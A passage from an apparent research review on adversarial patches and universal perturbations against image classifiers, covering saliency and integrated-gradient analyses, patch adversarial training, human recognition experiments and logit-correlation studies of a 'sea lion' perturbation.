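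In one example, a photograph of a sports car that the network classified as "iPod" with 98% probability, the repair strengthened the front of the car and its surroundings and left the patch almost untouched. In other examples, the repair made changes both inside and outside the patch. If the patch dominated how the network processed the scene, one might expect the changes to be mainly inside it.

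To measure this, they repaired 2,800 images (28 patches on 100 photographs) and looked for the 42-by-42 window that changed most. They ranked the windows once by the largest single change and once by the sum of all changes.

| Share of images where the top window overlaps the patch | Largest change | Sum of changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valid values only | 0.6–0.7% | 5.2–5.4% |
| Unlimited values | 0.4–0.5% | 0.13–0.15% |

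A window placed at random would overlap a patch in the corner about 2.7% of the time. The repairs rarely centred on the patch, and by most of these measures did so less often than chance. Karmon and colleagues conclude that the patch is not particularly salient to the network, which may fail to locate it.

The measurement seems sound, but the conclusion goes too far. The patched photograph differs from the original only inside the patch, so the patch must have caused the error. A gradient measures how much the score would change if the pixels were altered slightly further, which can be very different from how much the existing pixels contribute.

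Suppose that a patch adds $20 \times \min(m, 1)$ to the logit of "baseball", where $m$ is the amount of baseball evidence in the patch, and that $m = 3$. Covering the patch would lower the logit by 20. But weakening the patch by a tenth reduces $m$ only to 2.7, which leaves the logit unchanged, so the gradient inside the patch is zero. A gradient-based repair would have to change the rest of the photograph, even though the patch alone causes the misclassification.

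Optimizing a patch also flattens the gradient inside it, because the optimizer has already moved those pixels as far as it usefully could towards the target class. It has not done this for the rest of the photograph. However, patch pixels at the limit of the valid range may still have a large gradient, because clipping stops them from moving further. This might explain why the summed changes overlapped the valid-value patches far more often than the unlimited ones.

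The photograph also has 50 times the area of the patch. Spreading small changes over it to reach a chosen class amounts to making an image-specific perturbation, and such perturbations are known to change standard networks' predictions easily.

### Integrated gradients point to the patch

A method called integrated gradients avoids the problem of flat gradients. It fades the image in from a baseline $x'$, usually plain black, and adds up the gradients along the way. Pixel $i$ of image $x$ receives the attribution

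$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example above, $m$ would rise from 0 to 3 as the patch faded in. The logit would climb steeply until $m$ reached 1 and then stay flat, and the patch would receive credit for all 20 logits.

*Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Jha, Jha and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to Inception v3 with a 50-by-50-pixel LaVAN-type baseball patch. The patch succeeded on 747 of 1,000 photographs. Most of the pixels with high attributions lay inside the patch, and blacking out the top 0.4% of pixels changed the label in 99.2% of the successful attacks. Toaster and banana patches made with Brown and colleagues' method gave similar results.

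The change of label is weaker evidence than it looks because it is not specific to patches. Blacking out the same share of pixels also changed the label of about a third of clean photographs and 97% of images with one type of faint image-specific perturbation. The location of the high-attribution pixels matters more, but Jha and colleagues give only examples and do not count how many fell inside the patch.

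A defence called *Jujutsu* (2021) suggests how the two results might fit together. It searches for patches by averaging ordinary gradients over several noisy copies of an image. The pixel with the largest value could still lie outside the patch, so the method also averages over neighbouring pixels before choosing a region. A patch can therefore stand out as an area even when the largest value is elsewhere.

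LaVAN's test is evidence against one version of the salience hypothesis, that the network's output is most sensitive to the pixels of the patch. The test does not bear on another version, which integrated gradients support, that the patch contributes more to the output than anything else in the photograph.

### A police van, a ladybug, an orange and a fire salamander

Metzen and colleagues studied defences against patches and published pictures of the strongest patches they could find against each defence. The patches measure 24 by 24 pixels and cover about 14% of an image. The optimizer raised the loss on the correct label without targeting a particular wrong class. Any resemblance between a patch and the class it produces is therefore more striking than in a patch optimized for a chosen class, such as toaster.

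Metzen and colleagues ran each attack starting from random noise and starting from a piece of a real photograph. In some runs they also filtered fine detail out of the patch. The table shows how the network classified a photograph of a chimpanzee with the strongest patch of each kind. An asterisk marks the patches they name as examples of a resemblance.

| Training method | Start from noise | Start from a photograph | Fine detail removed | Accuracy: clean, then worst patch |
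| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | pop bottle | lifeboat | police van* | 55%, 2% |
| Shared adversarial training | ladybug* | orange* | chimpanzee | 58%, 6% |
| Universal adversarial training | chimpanzee | acorn | fire salamander* | 49%, 9% |
| Meta adversarial training | chimpanzee | chimpanzee | chimpanzee | 59%, 53% |

Three of the four patches were made in ways that make a resemblance more likely. The procedure for the orange patch tries many photographs as starting images and keeps the most damaging one, so the starting image may already have looked like an orange. A filter suppressed static in the police van and salamander patches, much as penalties do in feature visualization. Only the ladybug patch started from plain noise and had no filter. Metzen and colleagues attribute the salamander error to the patch's characteristic texture.

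Three of the four patches also come from networks with some form of adversarial training. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, 2018) introduced shared adversarial training, which computes one pattern for a group of training images at a time. Universal adversarial training keeps a single pattern and updates it together with the network's weights. Here both methods used patches, and both failed against stronger attacks. Partial robustness may produce more recognizable patches, but four hand-picked examples cannot establish that.

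### Training directly against patches

Meta adversarial training, the method that Metzen and colleagues propose, keeps a stock of 1,000 patches. Each has a fixed target class and starts as a shrunken photograph of that class. For each training image, the procedure

1. draws five patches from the stock and picks the one that raises the loss most;
2. improves it with five gradient steps;
3. trains the network to give the correct label despite the improved patch; and
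4. moves the stored patch a quarter of the way towards the improved version.

Training thus keeps exposing the network to patches that are close to the best available against its current weights. After training, even the most damaging attack left its accuracy at 53%, only 2 percentage points below a standard network's accuracy on clean images.

Attacks on this network produced no interpretable patches. The patches hardly worked, so they give little information about what the network uses and do not show that it had switched to cues people cannot see. The network also classified images correctly when Metzen and colleagues applied the recognizable patches from other networks. Most likely, it had learned to discount a small square of class-like content that does not match the rest of the image, which is what the training rewarded.

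The same method had a different result on a traffic-light detector. A patch optimized against the defended detector resembles traffic lights, although it did not stop the detector from finding the real ones. A detector is supposed to report a traffic light wherever it finds one, so a patch that looks like one is still a sensible way to cause a false alarm. But against a version of the detector whose stored patches started from photographs, three different attacks all produced a red and cyan pattern that caused no false detections.

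### Training against faint perturbations

If someone adjusts the pixels of a photograph to raise a standard network's score for a chosen class, the result is usually a grainy version of the same photograph. A network given the usual adversarial training, against faint perturbations, instead yields an image that looks like the class, and this effect is well documented. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found the same effect with randomized smoothing, another way of making networks robust. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) likewise reports that large targeted perturbations contain class-related changes on a robust network but not on a standard one. In these experiments the optimizer works on one photograph at a time and can change all of it, so the resulting images are not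 universal patches.

Mummadi and colleagues studied a closer case, universal perturbations, though these are not patches either. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, a pattern had to change pixel values by up to 8.4 (on the 0–255 scale) to make a standard network misclassify 75% of images. After the network underwent shared adversarial training, the pattern had to change them by up to 25.6 and was clearly visible.

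A visible pattern does not have to look like a class, however. On this subset, the patterns for networks with ordinary adversarial training still looked like fine-grained noise, while those for networks with shared adversarial training were smoother. On the small images of CIFAR-10, the patterns became "even object-like" as the training perturbations grew stronger. The clearest case involves a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. Mummadi and colleagues looked for one pattern that would make the network output the labels of a particular other street for any input image. After shared adversarial training, the pattern visibly contained parts of that street.

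Their explanation also applies to patches. An image-specific perturbation can both add structure from the target and weaken structure already in the image, such as the edge of a windowsill. A universal pattern cannot erase edges it does not line up with, so it has to rely on adding structure. If robust training then makes faint additions useless, only strong, recognizable ones remain. A patch does hide whatever lies beneath it, but what it will cover cannot be predicted during optimization.

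Two studies of patches show that training a network against faint perturbations (adversarial training) changes how patches work, but they don't establish what the patches look like. Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, made image-specific patches covering 0.5% of the image and tried them all over each photograph. On adversarially trained networks, the patches did the most damage where the features of the correct class were, so a map of the damage resembled an outline of those features. Standard networks showed no such pattern. With patches in the most damaging position, accuracy was 0–4% for standard networks and 15–21% for adversarially trained ones.

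In *ImageNet-Patch*, Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) used three standard networks to make universal patches for ten classes, including "banana", "plate" and "electric guitar", and then tested the patches on other networks. The patches cover about 5% of the image.

| Network outside the training set | Accuracy: clean, then with patch | Target class comes first | Target class in the top ten |
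| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inception v3 (standard) | 70%, 41% | 10.6% | 43% |
| GoogLeNet (standard) | 70%, 47% | 9.0% | 48% |
| MobileNet (standard) | 74%, 54% | 1.7% | 14% |
| Three ResNet-50s (adversarially trained) | 54–64%, 39–50% | 0.3–0.5% | 3–5% |

With a patch present, the adversarially trained networks made more mistakes but almost never predicted the patch's target class. Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025) reported compatible results in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, where they counted every wrong answer. When placed at random, the "plate" patch changed the answer on 39% of images for a standard ResNet-50 and 36% for an adversarially trained one. Some of those errors may occur because the patch covers part of the object.

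Networks that depend more on visible features hardly ever predicted the ten patches' classes, though they should have done so more often if the patches showed those classes as clearly as a photograph would. This suggests that much of what makes the patches work on standard networks is not recognizable to people. The inference is uncertain because MobileNet, which had no adversarial training, also resisted the patches fairly well, and because a patch covering 5% of an image may be too small to change a robust network's prediction, whatever it shows.

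None of these studies ran the more direct experiment of optimizing the same universal patches against a standard and an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier and comparing the pictures. Going by the results on whole images, the patches for the adversarially trained classifier should look more like their classes and would probably have to be larger to work.

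## Whether people can recognize the target class

Everyone who has described the toaster patch and the 14 LaVAN patches as looking like their targets knew the targets beforehand. Psychologists have tested whether people can work out the class without being told it, but mostly with other kinds of images that fool networks.

### Guessing the machine's answer

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told people online that a machine had labeled some pictures in surprising ways, and asked them to guess each label. Three of the experiments, and a variant of the third, used 48 abstract patterns that the network AlexNet classified as objects such as "bagel" and "pinwheel". Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had made the patterns in 2015 with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly mutates images and keeps those that a network scores highest for a class.

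In the first experiment, 200 people saw each pattern with two labels, the machine's and one drawn at random from the other 47. They chose the machine's label 74% of the time. Zhou and Firestone recognized that colour alone might explain this, since an orange-yellow blob fits "bagel" better than "pinwheel". They therefore ran a second experiment with the machine's first and second choices, such as "bagel" and "pretzel", and a third showing all 48 labels at once.

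After the first experiment, they reported how many people beat chance and not how often people agreed with the machine. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, calculated the average agreement from the published data. The last column of the table corrects their averages for lucky guesses. If someone knows the answer for a share $r$ of the images and guesses blindly on the rest, with chance $c$ of being right, the agreement is $a = r + (1-r)c$, and so

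$$r = \frac{a-c}{1-c}$$

| Images | Options | People above chance | Average agreement (chance) | Corrected for guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 48 evolved patterns | machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74% (50%) | 48% |
| Same patterns | machine's first or second choice | 91% | 62% (50%) | 23% |
| Same patterns | 48 labels | 88% | 10% (2%) | 8% |
| 8 images like television static | which of the 8 fits a given label | 81% | 29% (12.5%) | 19% |
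| 100 altered handwritten digits | the 9 other digits | 89% | 16% (11%) | 6% |
| 22 photographs with a LaVAN patch | machine's label or a random one | 87% | 73% (50%) | 47% |
| 106 textured 3D objects | machine's label or a random one | 83% | 60% (50%) | 19% |

The two scoring methods give very different impressions. With 48 labels, a person who agreed with the machine on 2 of 48 patterns counted as above chance, and so did half of those who agreed on exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that 45% of blindfolded participants would have counted as above chance. Across both versions of the experiment, none of the 335 people given the 48 labels agreed with the machine on half the patterns.

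The rate in the last column dropped from 48% to 8% even though the patterns were the same. Someone who recognizes a bagel should also find "bagel" in a long list, so most of the success with two labels probably came from ruling out the worse one. However, the long list may exaggerate the drop, since Firestone later noted that people often answered within seconds, too fast to have read every label.

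The LaVAN images are the closest to universal patches. Zhou and Firestone mention "jaguar" and "milk can" as targets, and Karmon and colleagues made universal patches for both, so these are probably the same patches. People preferred the machine's label on all 22 images. But they saw five photographs of each of the two classes they were choosing between, so they could match colours and textures without recognizing anything in the patch.

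### Harder alternatives

Dujmović and colleagues tested the guessing explanation by choosing wrong labels that also fit the picture. For example, participants saw a fluorescent orange curve that AlexNet classified as "volcano" and chose between "lighter", "missile", "table lamp" and "volcano". Across ten patterns with four labels each, participants chose the network's label 49.8% of the time when the wrong labels were random and 28.5% when they also fit the picture. Random guessing would give 25%. The network's confidence in its label was above 99%, with all 999 alternatives available.

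The choice of image mattered as much. Dujmović and colleagues asked 100 people which of five evolved patterns for a class looked most like it and which looked least like it, then tested other people on both. When the alternative labels were random, agreement with the network was well above chance for the patterns judged most similar and below chance for those judged least similar, though the network was equally confident about both. In an earlier version of the work, *Humans cannot decipher adversarial images* (2019), agreement ranged from 5% to 59% depending on the pattern when people had ten labels to choose from. A few patterns, such as one for "chainlink fence", look like the object. One striking patch is therefore weak evidence of how recognizable patches usually are.

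They also made static-like images themselves, by taking gradient steps from random noise. When people had to pick which of three such images contained a given class, they did no better than chance overall, and no single image was identified significantly more often than chance. Unlike a universal patch, these images did not have to keep working when moved or rotated.

Firestone reviewed the paper for the journal *eLife*, which published the review together with a response from Dujmović and colleagues. Firestone argued that the 2019 study aimed only to refute the claim by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune that such images were "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". For that purpose it is enough that nearly everyone does better than chance, just as a diet on which 95% of people lose some weight is not totally ineffective. Firestone also objected that people had picked the competitive labels because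 they fit the images, so other people would naturally find them tempting. Nguyen had since conceded to Firestone that "totally unrecognizable" might have been an overstatement.

Dujmović and colleagues accepted that their results are consistent with the modest claim, but replied that the 2019 paper had made stronger claims, of "surprisingly universal agreement" and of "core visual features" shared with the real objects.

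Firestone is right about the modest claim, but a patch that looks more like a toaster than a goose doesn't necessarily look like a toaster. The competitive labels are therefore the more relevant test, and nobody has repeated the LaVAN experiment with them.

### Sixty-three milliseconds

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues asked instead whether an attack on networks could change what people see. They used image-specific perturbations rather than patches. These changed each pixel value by up to 32 on the 0–255 scale (40 in one condition), which is visible but leaves the object recognizable.

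They computed each perturbation against ten ImageNet networks at once. They gave each network an input layer that blurs the image towards its edges, as the eye does, so that the attack could not rely on detail that people would miss. The 38 participants saw an image for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten flashes of random black-and-white patterns, and then pressed one of two buttons to choose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage.

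Two controls address the objection that any perturbation makes a picture harder to read:

- In one condition, the perturbation was upside down. It had the same contrast and texture but no longer lined up with the image. It hardly affected two networks that had not been used to make the attack, while the upright version fooled them 57–89% of the time.
- In another, neither answer was right. A participant might see an airplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". If the perturbation only degraded the picture, people would choose "dog" half the time.

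People chose the targeted class significantly more than half the time for all three pairs. They were also less accurate with the upright perturbation than with the inverted one, clearly for the pets and vegetables ($p < 0.001$) and less clearly for spiders and snakes ($p = 0.05$). But the effect was small. Dujmović and colleagues put the loss of accuracy compared with clean images at less than 10%. In an earlier version of the paper, *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision* (2018), accuracy was lower with the upright perturbation than with the inverted one in 61 of 91 combinations of person and class pair. Many people did more than one pair.

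With more time to look, people could usually still see the true class. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), a follow-up, extends the work to subtler perturbations. These experiments show that some of what biases a network towards "dog" also biases people towards it, but they don't show that people see a dog.

### More networks, more meaning?

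An attack computed for one network and one view usually looks meaningless, even when magnified. But the 2018 version reports that when Elsayed and colleagues altered a photograph of a cat to fool more and more networks at once, the result looked increasingly like a dog. They saw the same tendency in attacks that had to work from many viewpoints, including the toaster patch.

A possible reason is that an attack on ten networks can hardly rely on adversarial bugs, the flaws specific to one set of weights, so it may use the visible features of real dogs instead. This reasoning should apply even more strongly to universal patches, especially the toaster patch, which attacks five networks. Zhou and Firestone conjecture from this that if an attack is visible, robust and transferable, and the network it fools recognizes objects about as well as people do, the resulting images will tend to resemble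 their target class.

Elsayed and colleagues judged the resemblance themselves and urged caution. An image that looks more like a dog may be fooling people better, or it may just be closer to a real picture of a dog. This distinction matters less for a patch, because if the patch really depicts its class, that would answer the question of what it contains.

Dujmović and colleagues tested part of the conjecture with 20 evolved images on which at least nine of ten networks confidently agreed. With competitive labels, two networks picked at random gave the same answer more than 90% of the time, but a network and a person did so only about 10% of the time. Agreement between networks and people was roughly the same for images that the networks agreed on less.

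This counts against the conjecture, but less than it first appears to, because one of the researchers had already removed any candidates that were simply pictures of the class. That filtering suits a study of images that fool only machines, but it excludes the cases that would show transferable images coming to resemble their class. The images had also not been optimized to survive shifts and rotations.

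Resistance to attack might also bring networks closer to people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of four adversarially trained networks disagree, with one answering "lion", for example, and the other "race car". Sixty people chose between the two labels, and each network matched their choices about half the time (48.6–51.3%). Much of this follows from the design, because exactly one of the two networks agrees with whichever label a person picks, so the four networks have to average 50%.

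A comparison with 17 other robust networks, which played no part in making the pictures, is more informative. These networks agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. So people might clearly see something in a patch optimized against a robust network, but not its target class.

### Knowing the name in advance

Telling people what a pattern is supposed to show changes what they see in it. The review *Outcome Knowledge and False Belief* describes an experiment in which children and adults saw pictures with all but a small part covered. Those who had first seen the whole picture overestimated how likely a newcomer was to guess what it was. *Spatial Frequency Integration During Active Perception* discusses a related effect, visual hindsight bias, in which people who know what to expect detect it at a different threshold from people who do not.

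Someone who reads the caption "toaster" and then finds two slots in a swirl of colour is in the same position as the people who saw the picture uncovered. A list of labels helps in the same way, though less, because it tells people what to look for. Zhou and Firestone themselves think it unlikely that people could easily name the target classes without some idea of the options.

They add that a network doesn't label images unaided either, since it has to choose from its 1,000 labels. They compare its output to a person saying that a cloud looks like a dog without believing that it is one. This is a fair defence of using forced choice to compare people with machines, but it doesn't help establish whether a patch depicts its target, because a patch, like a cloud, can look like many things.

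### What people have been asked about patches

No published study appears to have shown universal patches to people who did not know the targets and asked them to name what they saw. In the closest study, *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) retrained a network to label, for example, photographs containing a fork as "cicada". They then made images for the class "cicada" with nine methods, including Brown and colleagues' patch method, and asked 100 people per method to pick the hidden trigger from eight options.

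People identified the right trigger no more than half the time with any method, compared with 12.5% by guessing, and the patches ranked in the middle. These scores don't measure how recognizable the target class was, because people were looking for the trigger. When the trigger was a fork and the target class was a cicada, even a patch that showed a perfect cicada would not have helped them.

Other patch studies measured different things. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (2021) used a second network's confidence to estimate how realistic a patch would look to a person, which assumes that networks and people agree, the very point in dispute. In a test for *IAP* (2025), 28 people with a machine-learning background looked for its barely visible patches. They detected 4.2% of them but were not asked what the patches depicted.

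### A test that would settle it

The missing experiment would be cheap. It needs about 100 target classes, drawn at random from those that most people can name, with three patches per class from separate runs of the optimizer. Nobody should discard patches for looking too much or too little like their class. The rest could go as follows:

1. A hundred people each see 60 patches on a plain background, never two for the same class, and type what each one looks like. They may also answer "cannot tell". *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) offers that button in its own tests with people, because forced choice without it mixes recognition with lucky guesses.
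2. Mixed in with the patches are small photographs of the same classes, to show how well people can do at that size, and noise optimized for a single photograph and position.
3. Judges who don't know which answer belongs to which patch decide whether each answer names the target, a broader category ("frog" for "tree frog") or something else.
4. To allow for luck, the experimenter counts how often the answers to *other* patches would have matched the same target. If people write "frog" for anything green, this exposes it.
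5. A second group learns the target's name and rates the resemblance. A third group chooses between the target and the most common wrong answers from the first group.

That would give 6,000 answers, or 20 per patch. If the naming rate varies between classes with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the average over 100 classes would have a margin of error of about 6 points.

If the first group named most targets, the patches would depict their classes in the ordinary sense. If the first group failed but the third did well, the patches would contain visible cues to the class that are too weak for people to identify it unaided. If only the people who knew the name saw a resemblance, that resemblance would come mostly from knowing the name.

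## What a classifier registers from a sea lion perturbation

Researchers can also study what a pattern contains by measuring how the network responds to the pattern alone, without asking people. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) did this for universal perturbations, which are not patches. Their main example is a faint pattern that makes networks classify almost any photograph as "sea lion". They concluded that universal perturbations "contain dominant features, and images behave like noise to them". This reverses the usual description, since a person looking at the perturbed photograph sees mostly the photograph.

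### Comparing three lists of logits

The method has four steps:

1. Run the network on a photograph $a$ and record all 1,000 logits as a list, $L_a$.
2. Run it on the pattern $b$ alone and record $L_b$.
3. Add the two pixel by pixel, run the network on $c = a + b$, and record $L_c$.
4. Calculate how strongly $L_c$ correlates with $L_a$ and with $L_b$.

Step 4 uses the Pearson correlation coefficient. For two lists $u$ and $v$ with averages $\bar u$ and $\bar v$, it is

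$$r(u,v) = \frac{\sum_k (u_k-\bar u)(v_k-\bar v)}{\sqrt{\sum_k (u_k-\bar u)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k (v_k-\bar v)^2}}$$

It ranges from $-1$ to $1$, and 0 means no linear relationship. Suppose there were only five classes, with these invented logits:

| Class | Photograph alone | Pattern alone | Both added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| lorikeet | 12 | −4 | −3 |
| macaw | 6 | −2 | −3 |
| sea lion | −4 | 10 | 15 |
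| grey whale | −6 | 4 | 3 |
| teapot | −8 | −8 | −12 |

Each column averages zero, so no mean has to be subtracted when computing correlations. The last column has a correlation of $276/\sqrt{200 \times 396} \approx 0.98$ with the pattern and $-36/\sqrt{296 \times 396} \approx -0.11$ with the photograph.

If the network added its responses to the photograph and the pattern, it would give "lorikeet" 8 and "sea lion" 6, and the correlations would be 0.71 with the photograph and 0.51 with the pattern. The wider gap in the example means that the network's response to the photograph has largely disappeared.

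To check the method, Zhang and colleagues added together the two photographs in each of 1,000 random ImageNet pairs and ran VGG19 on the sums. In 445 pairs, the network gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs. That photograph had the higher correlation in 96% of these cases, and the average correlations were 0.74 and 0.27. In the other 555 pairs, the network gave the sum a third label, and the averages were closer together, at 0.63 and 0.33. The comparison therefore usually identifies which photograph determines the label when one does, but an input can have a fairly high correlation without determining the label.

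### A lorikeet that becomes a sea lion

The coefficients for individual photographs are in the *Supplementary Material to Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images* (2020). In one set of tests, VGG19 classified a photograph of a lorikeet after Zhang and colleagues had added various things to it:

| Added to the photograph | Correlation with photograph | Correlation with addition | Top answer |
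| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photograph of a macaque | 0.88 | 0.41 | lorikeet, 98% |
| Random noise | 0.97 | 0.21 | lorikeet, 100% |
| Universal perturbation for "sea lion" | 0.06 | 0.95 | sea lion, 100% |
| Universal perturbation, no target | 0.14 | 0.84 | Yorkshire terrier, 6% |
| Image-specific perturbation for "sea lion" | 0.62 | 0.25 | sea lion, 8% |
| Image-specific perturbation, no target | 0.95 | −0.01 | macaw, 50% |

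With the universal sea lion pattern added, the classifier's output follows the pattern and is almost unrelated to the photograph. The pattern's strength alone can't explain this, because the pattern changes each pixel value by at most 10 on the 0–255 scale, while random noise with a standard deviation of about 25 still left a correlation of 0.91 with the photograph in another test.

By contrast, image-specific patterns change the label, but the output still correlates better with the photograph than with the pattern. Zhang and colleagues explain that such a pattern forms features of the target only in combination with the photograph it was made for. This fits the LaVAN experiment in which noise made for one photograph and position failed when moved by a single pixel.

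The universal result also holds for a space shuttle on ResNet152 (−0.12 with the photograph, 0.91 with the sea lion pattern) and for a water tower on AlexNet with a "fig" pattern (0.10 and 0.89). The image-specific result is less consistent. On AlexNet, the two correlations were almost equal, at 0.42 and 0.37.

A single very high logit for "sea lion" could in principle produce a high correlation. Suppose that the other 999 logits were unrelated in the two lists and that the target stood $h$ standard deviations above them in both. The correlation would then be about

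$$r \approx \frac{h^2/1000}{1 + h^2/1000}$$

A value of 0.95 would require $h \approx 138$. In the published plot, the combined logits spread over an axis from about −50 to 150. This rules out such an outlier, so the agreement must extend to many other classes.

### Did the objective decide the result?

Zhang and colleagues optimized the universal sea lion pattern with an objective of their own. In the notation of the patch objective, it is

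$$\min_{\delta \in \Delta} \; \mathbb{E}_x \Big[\max\big(\max_{k \neq c} S_k(x+\delta) - S_c(x+\delta),\; -10\big)\Big]$$

Once the target class leads by 10 logits on a photograph, that photograph stops contributing to the optimization. The optimizer treats the other classes' logits as fixed, so each step is chosen to raise the target's logit, not to lower the others. This objective encourages a pattern full of evidence for the target. The image-specific patterns came from PGD, a standard attack, so the two kinds of pattern may differ in their objectives as well as in the number of photographs each must work on.

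This probably isn't the main explanation. The untargeted universal perturbation still dominated the lorikeet image, even though its objective also rewards lowering the correct class. Ordinary cross-entropy also gave nearly the same attack success rate for "sea lion" on VGG19 as the special objective, 70.8% against 72.3%. But the published correlations for targeted universal patterns are for the special objective, and it would be easy to run the same analysis on a cross-entropy pattern as a check.

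Some photographs provoke a strong enough response to resist a universal pattern, rather than behaving like noise. The classifier still labelled a photograph of a pineapple "pineapple" with 99.9% probability after the sea lion pattern was added, and its output correlated at 0.85 with the photograph and 0.28 with the pattern. The same photograph also dominated a photograph of a jeep.

### Patterns made without ImageNet photographs

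If photographs are mere background, the optimizer should not need the ones that the network trained on. Zhang and colleagues therefore made patterns for eight classes using proxy photographs from other collections. COCO and Pascal VOC contain everyday objects, and Places365 contains scenes. They then measured the attack success rate on ImageNet test photographs:

| Photographs used to make the patterns | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG16 | VGG19 | ResNet152 |
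| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet training set | 48.6% | 59.9% | 75.0% | 71.6% | 66.3% |
| COCO | 47.2% | 59.8% | 75.1% | 68.8% | 65.7% |
| Pascal VOC | 46.9% | 58.9% | 74.7% | 68.8% | 65.2% |
| Places365 | 42.6% | 60.0% | 73.4% | 64.5% | 62.5% |

Most of the differences are small. The largest on VGG19 comes almost entirely from the class "fig", for which the Places365 pattern succeeded on 24.3% of photographs and the ImageNet pattern on 74.4%. Without it, the averages are 70.3% and 71.2%.

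The patterns evidently do not depend on anything specific to ImageNet photographs. This supports the claim that they contribute class content of their own, because a pattern that had to combine with particular features of its training photographs should work less well on a different collection. As with the toaster patch, that content must come from the network's weights.

The proxies must be real photographs. When Zhang and colleagues used plain white images instead, the sea lion pattern succeeded on only 0.1% of photographs on VGG19, although the network did classify the pattern alone as a sea lion. With random noise as the background, the success rate was zero, and the network classified the pattern alone as a zebra, perhaps because it was stripy. "Noise" is therefore a loose description of the photographs' role, since they interfere with the pattern in a way that random pixels do not,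 and the pattern becomes robust to this interference only by training against it. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (2025) likewise uses samples with varied semantic patterns instead of random noise.

The number of photographs matters too:

| Photographs used, sea lion pattern apparently typical of the set | ImageNet | Places365 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 66.0% | 0.7% |
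| 100 | 78.7% | 53.1% |
| 1,000 | 81.6% | 81.7% |

These are attack success rates on VGG16. Zhang and colleagues do not name the target class, but the rate with all ImageNet photographs, 82.6%, is close to the 82.3% they give elsewhere for "sea lion". With only ten photographs, the attack succeeds far more often using the network's own training data than using scenes from another collection. The two work equally well only at about a thousand photographs.

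### What the correlations leave open

A high correlation shows that the network responds to the pattern much as it does when the pattern is alone. It does not show which features cause that response. They could be whiskers and wet fur, or a texture that only VGG19 classifies as a sea lion.

Results on other networks suggest that much of the content is network-specific. A sea lion pattern made for VGG19 caused the closely related VGG16 to classify 44.5% of photographs as "sea lion", but the rate was at most 0.02% on AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet152. The pattern still caused many other errors on those three networks. A clear picture of a sea lion should have produced the "sea lion" label much more often, since all of the networks learned the class from the same photographs. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless see sea lion-like shapes in the patterns, and in *A Survey on Universal Adversarial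 Attack* (2021) they describe the features as "human-aligned", but they knew the target class, as did the people who described the toaster patch.

The survey also describes a geometric explanation, in which universal perturbations exploit directions that cross class boundaries for most photographs. This is compatible with the perturbations having class content, because a direction that moves almost any photograph towards "sea lion" could do so by adding sea lion features, but the correlations can't show whether it does.

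The coefficients also have a baseline that varies between networks. When Zhang and colleagues added random noise to the water tower, AlexNet's output correlated at 0.92 with the photograph and at 0.56 with the noise, although it still classified the image as "water tower" with 99% probability. The squares of these two coefficients add up to 1.16. The sum could not exceed 1 if the responses to the photograph and the noise were uncorrelated, as the method assumes, so AlexNet's responses to the two inputs must be correlated. But a baseline common to all inputs can't explain the sea lion result on VGG19, because it would also raise the photograph's correlation, which was only 0.06.

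Finally, a patch replaces part of a photograph instead of adding to it, and Zhang and colleagues tested only additive patterns. Researchers could adapt the correlation method by showing the network the patch on a plain background, but the result would depend on the background they chose.

The closest evidence for patches comes from the work on long feature vectors. Yu and colleagues took up the idea that images act like noise, and report that a universal patch changes the last feature map in nearly the same way whatever the photograph. The change is strongest at the patch and falls off around it in a bell shape. An additive pattern covers the whole image and does not concentrate the change in one place, so even if patches and additive patterns both dominate the photograph, they do so in different ways.

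### Looking inside the network

Measurements from hidden layers can show where a pattern takes over. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, used Zhang and colleagues' method to make additive patterns, and measured how concentrated each layer's activity was. They turned the layer's activations into probabilities with softmax and calculated the entropy

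$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

which is low when a few units dominate. In the early layers of ResNet-50, clean and perturbed photographs had similar entropies. In the deep layers, the perturbed photographs had much lower entropies, close to that of the pattern alone.

This agrees with the logit correlations, but entropy can be low whatever the dominant units represent. Sun and colleagues also fine-tuned the network on low-entropy images that they had made without knowing the attack's target class. This cut the attack success rate on ResNet-50 from 71.4% to 0.2%, so a defence can exploit the concentration without that information.

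Evidence of class features would have to link the dominant activity to something identifiable. *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression* (2019) does this for image-specific perturbations, using units that earlier analysis had matched to concepts such as "lamp" or "sofa". In a deep layer of a ResNet, the perturbations weakened object concepts related to the true label and strengthened those related to the target. Applying the same analysis to a universal patch would show whether a patch for "tree frog", for example, activates units that respond to frogs.

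### Concepts that a patch activates

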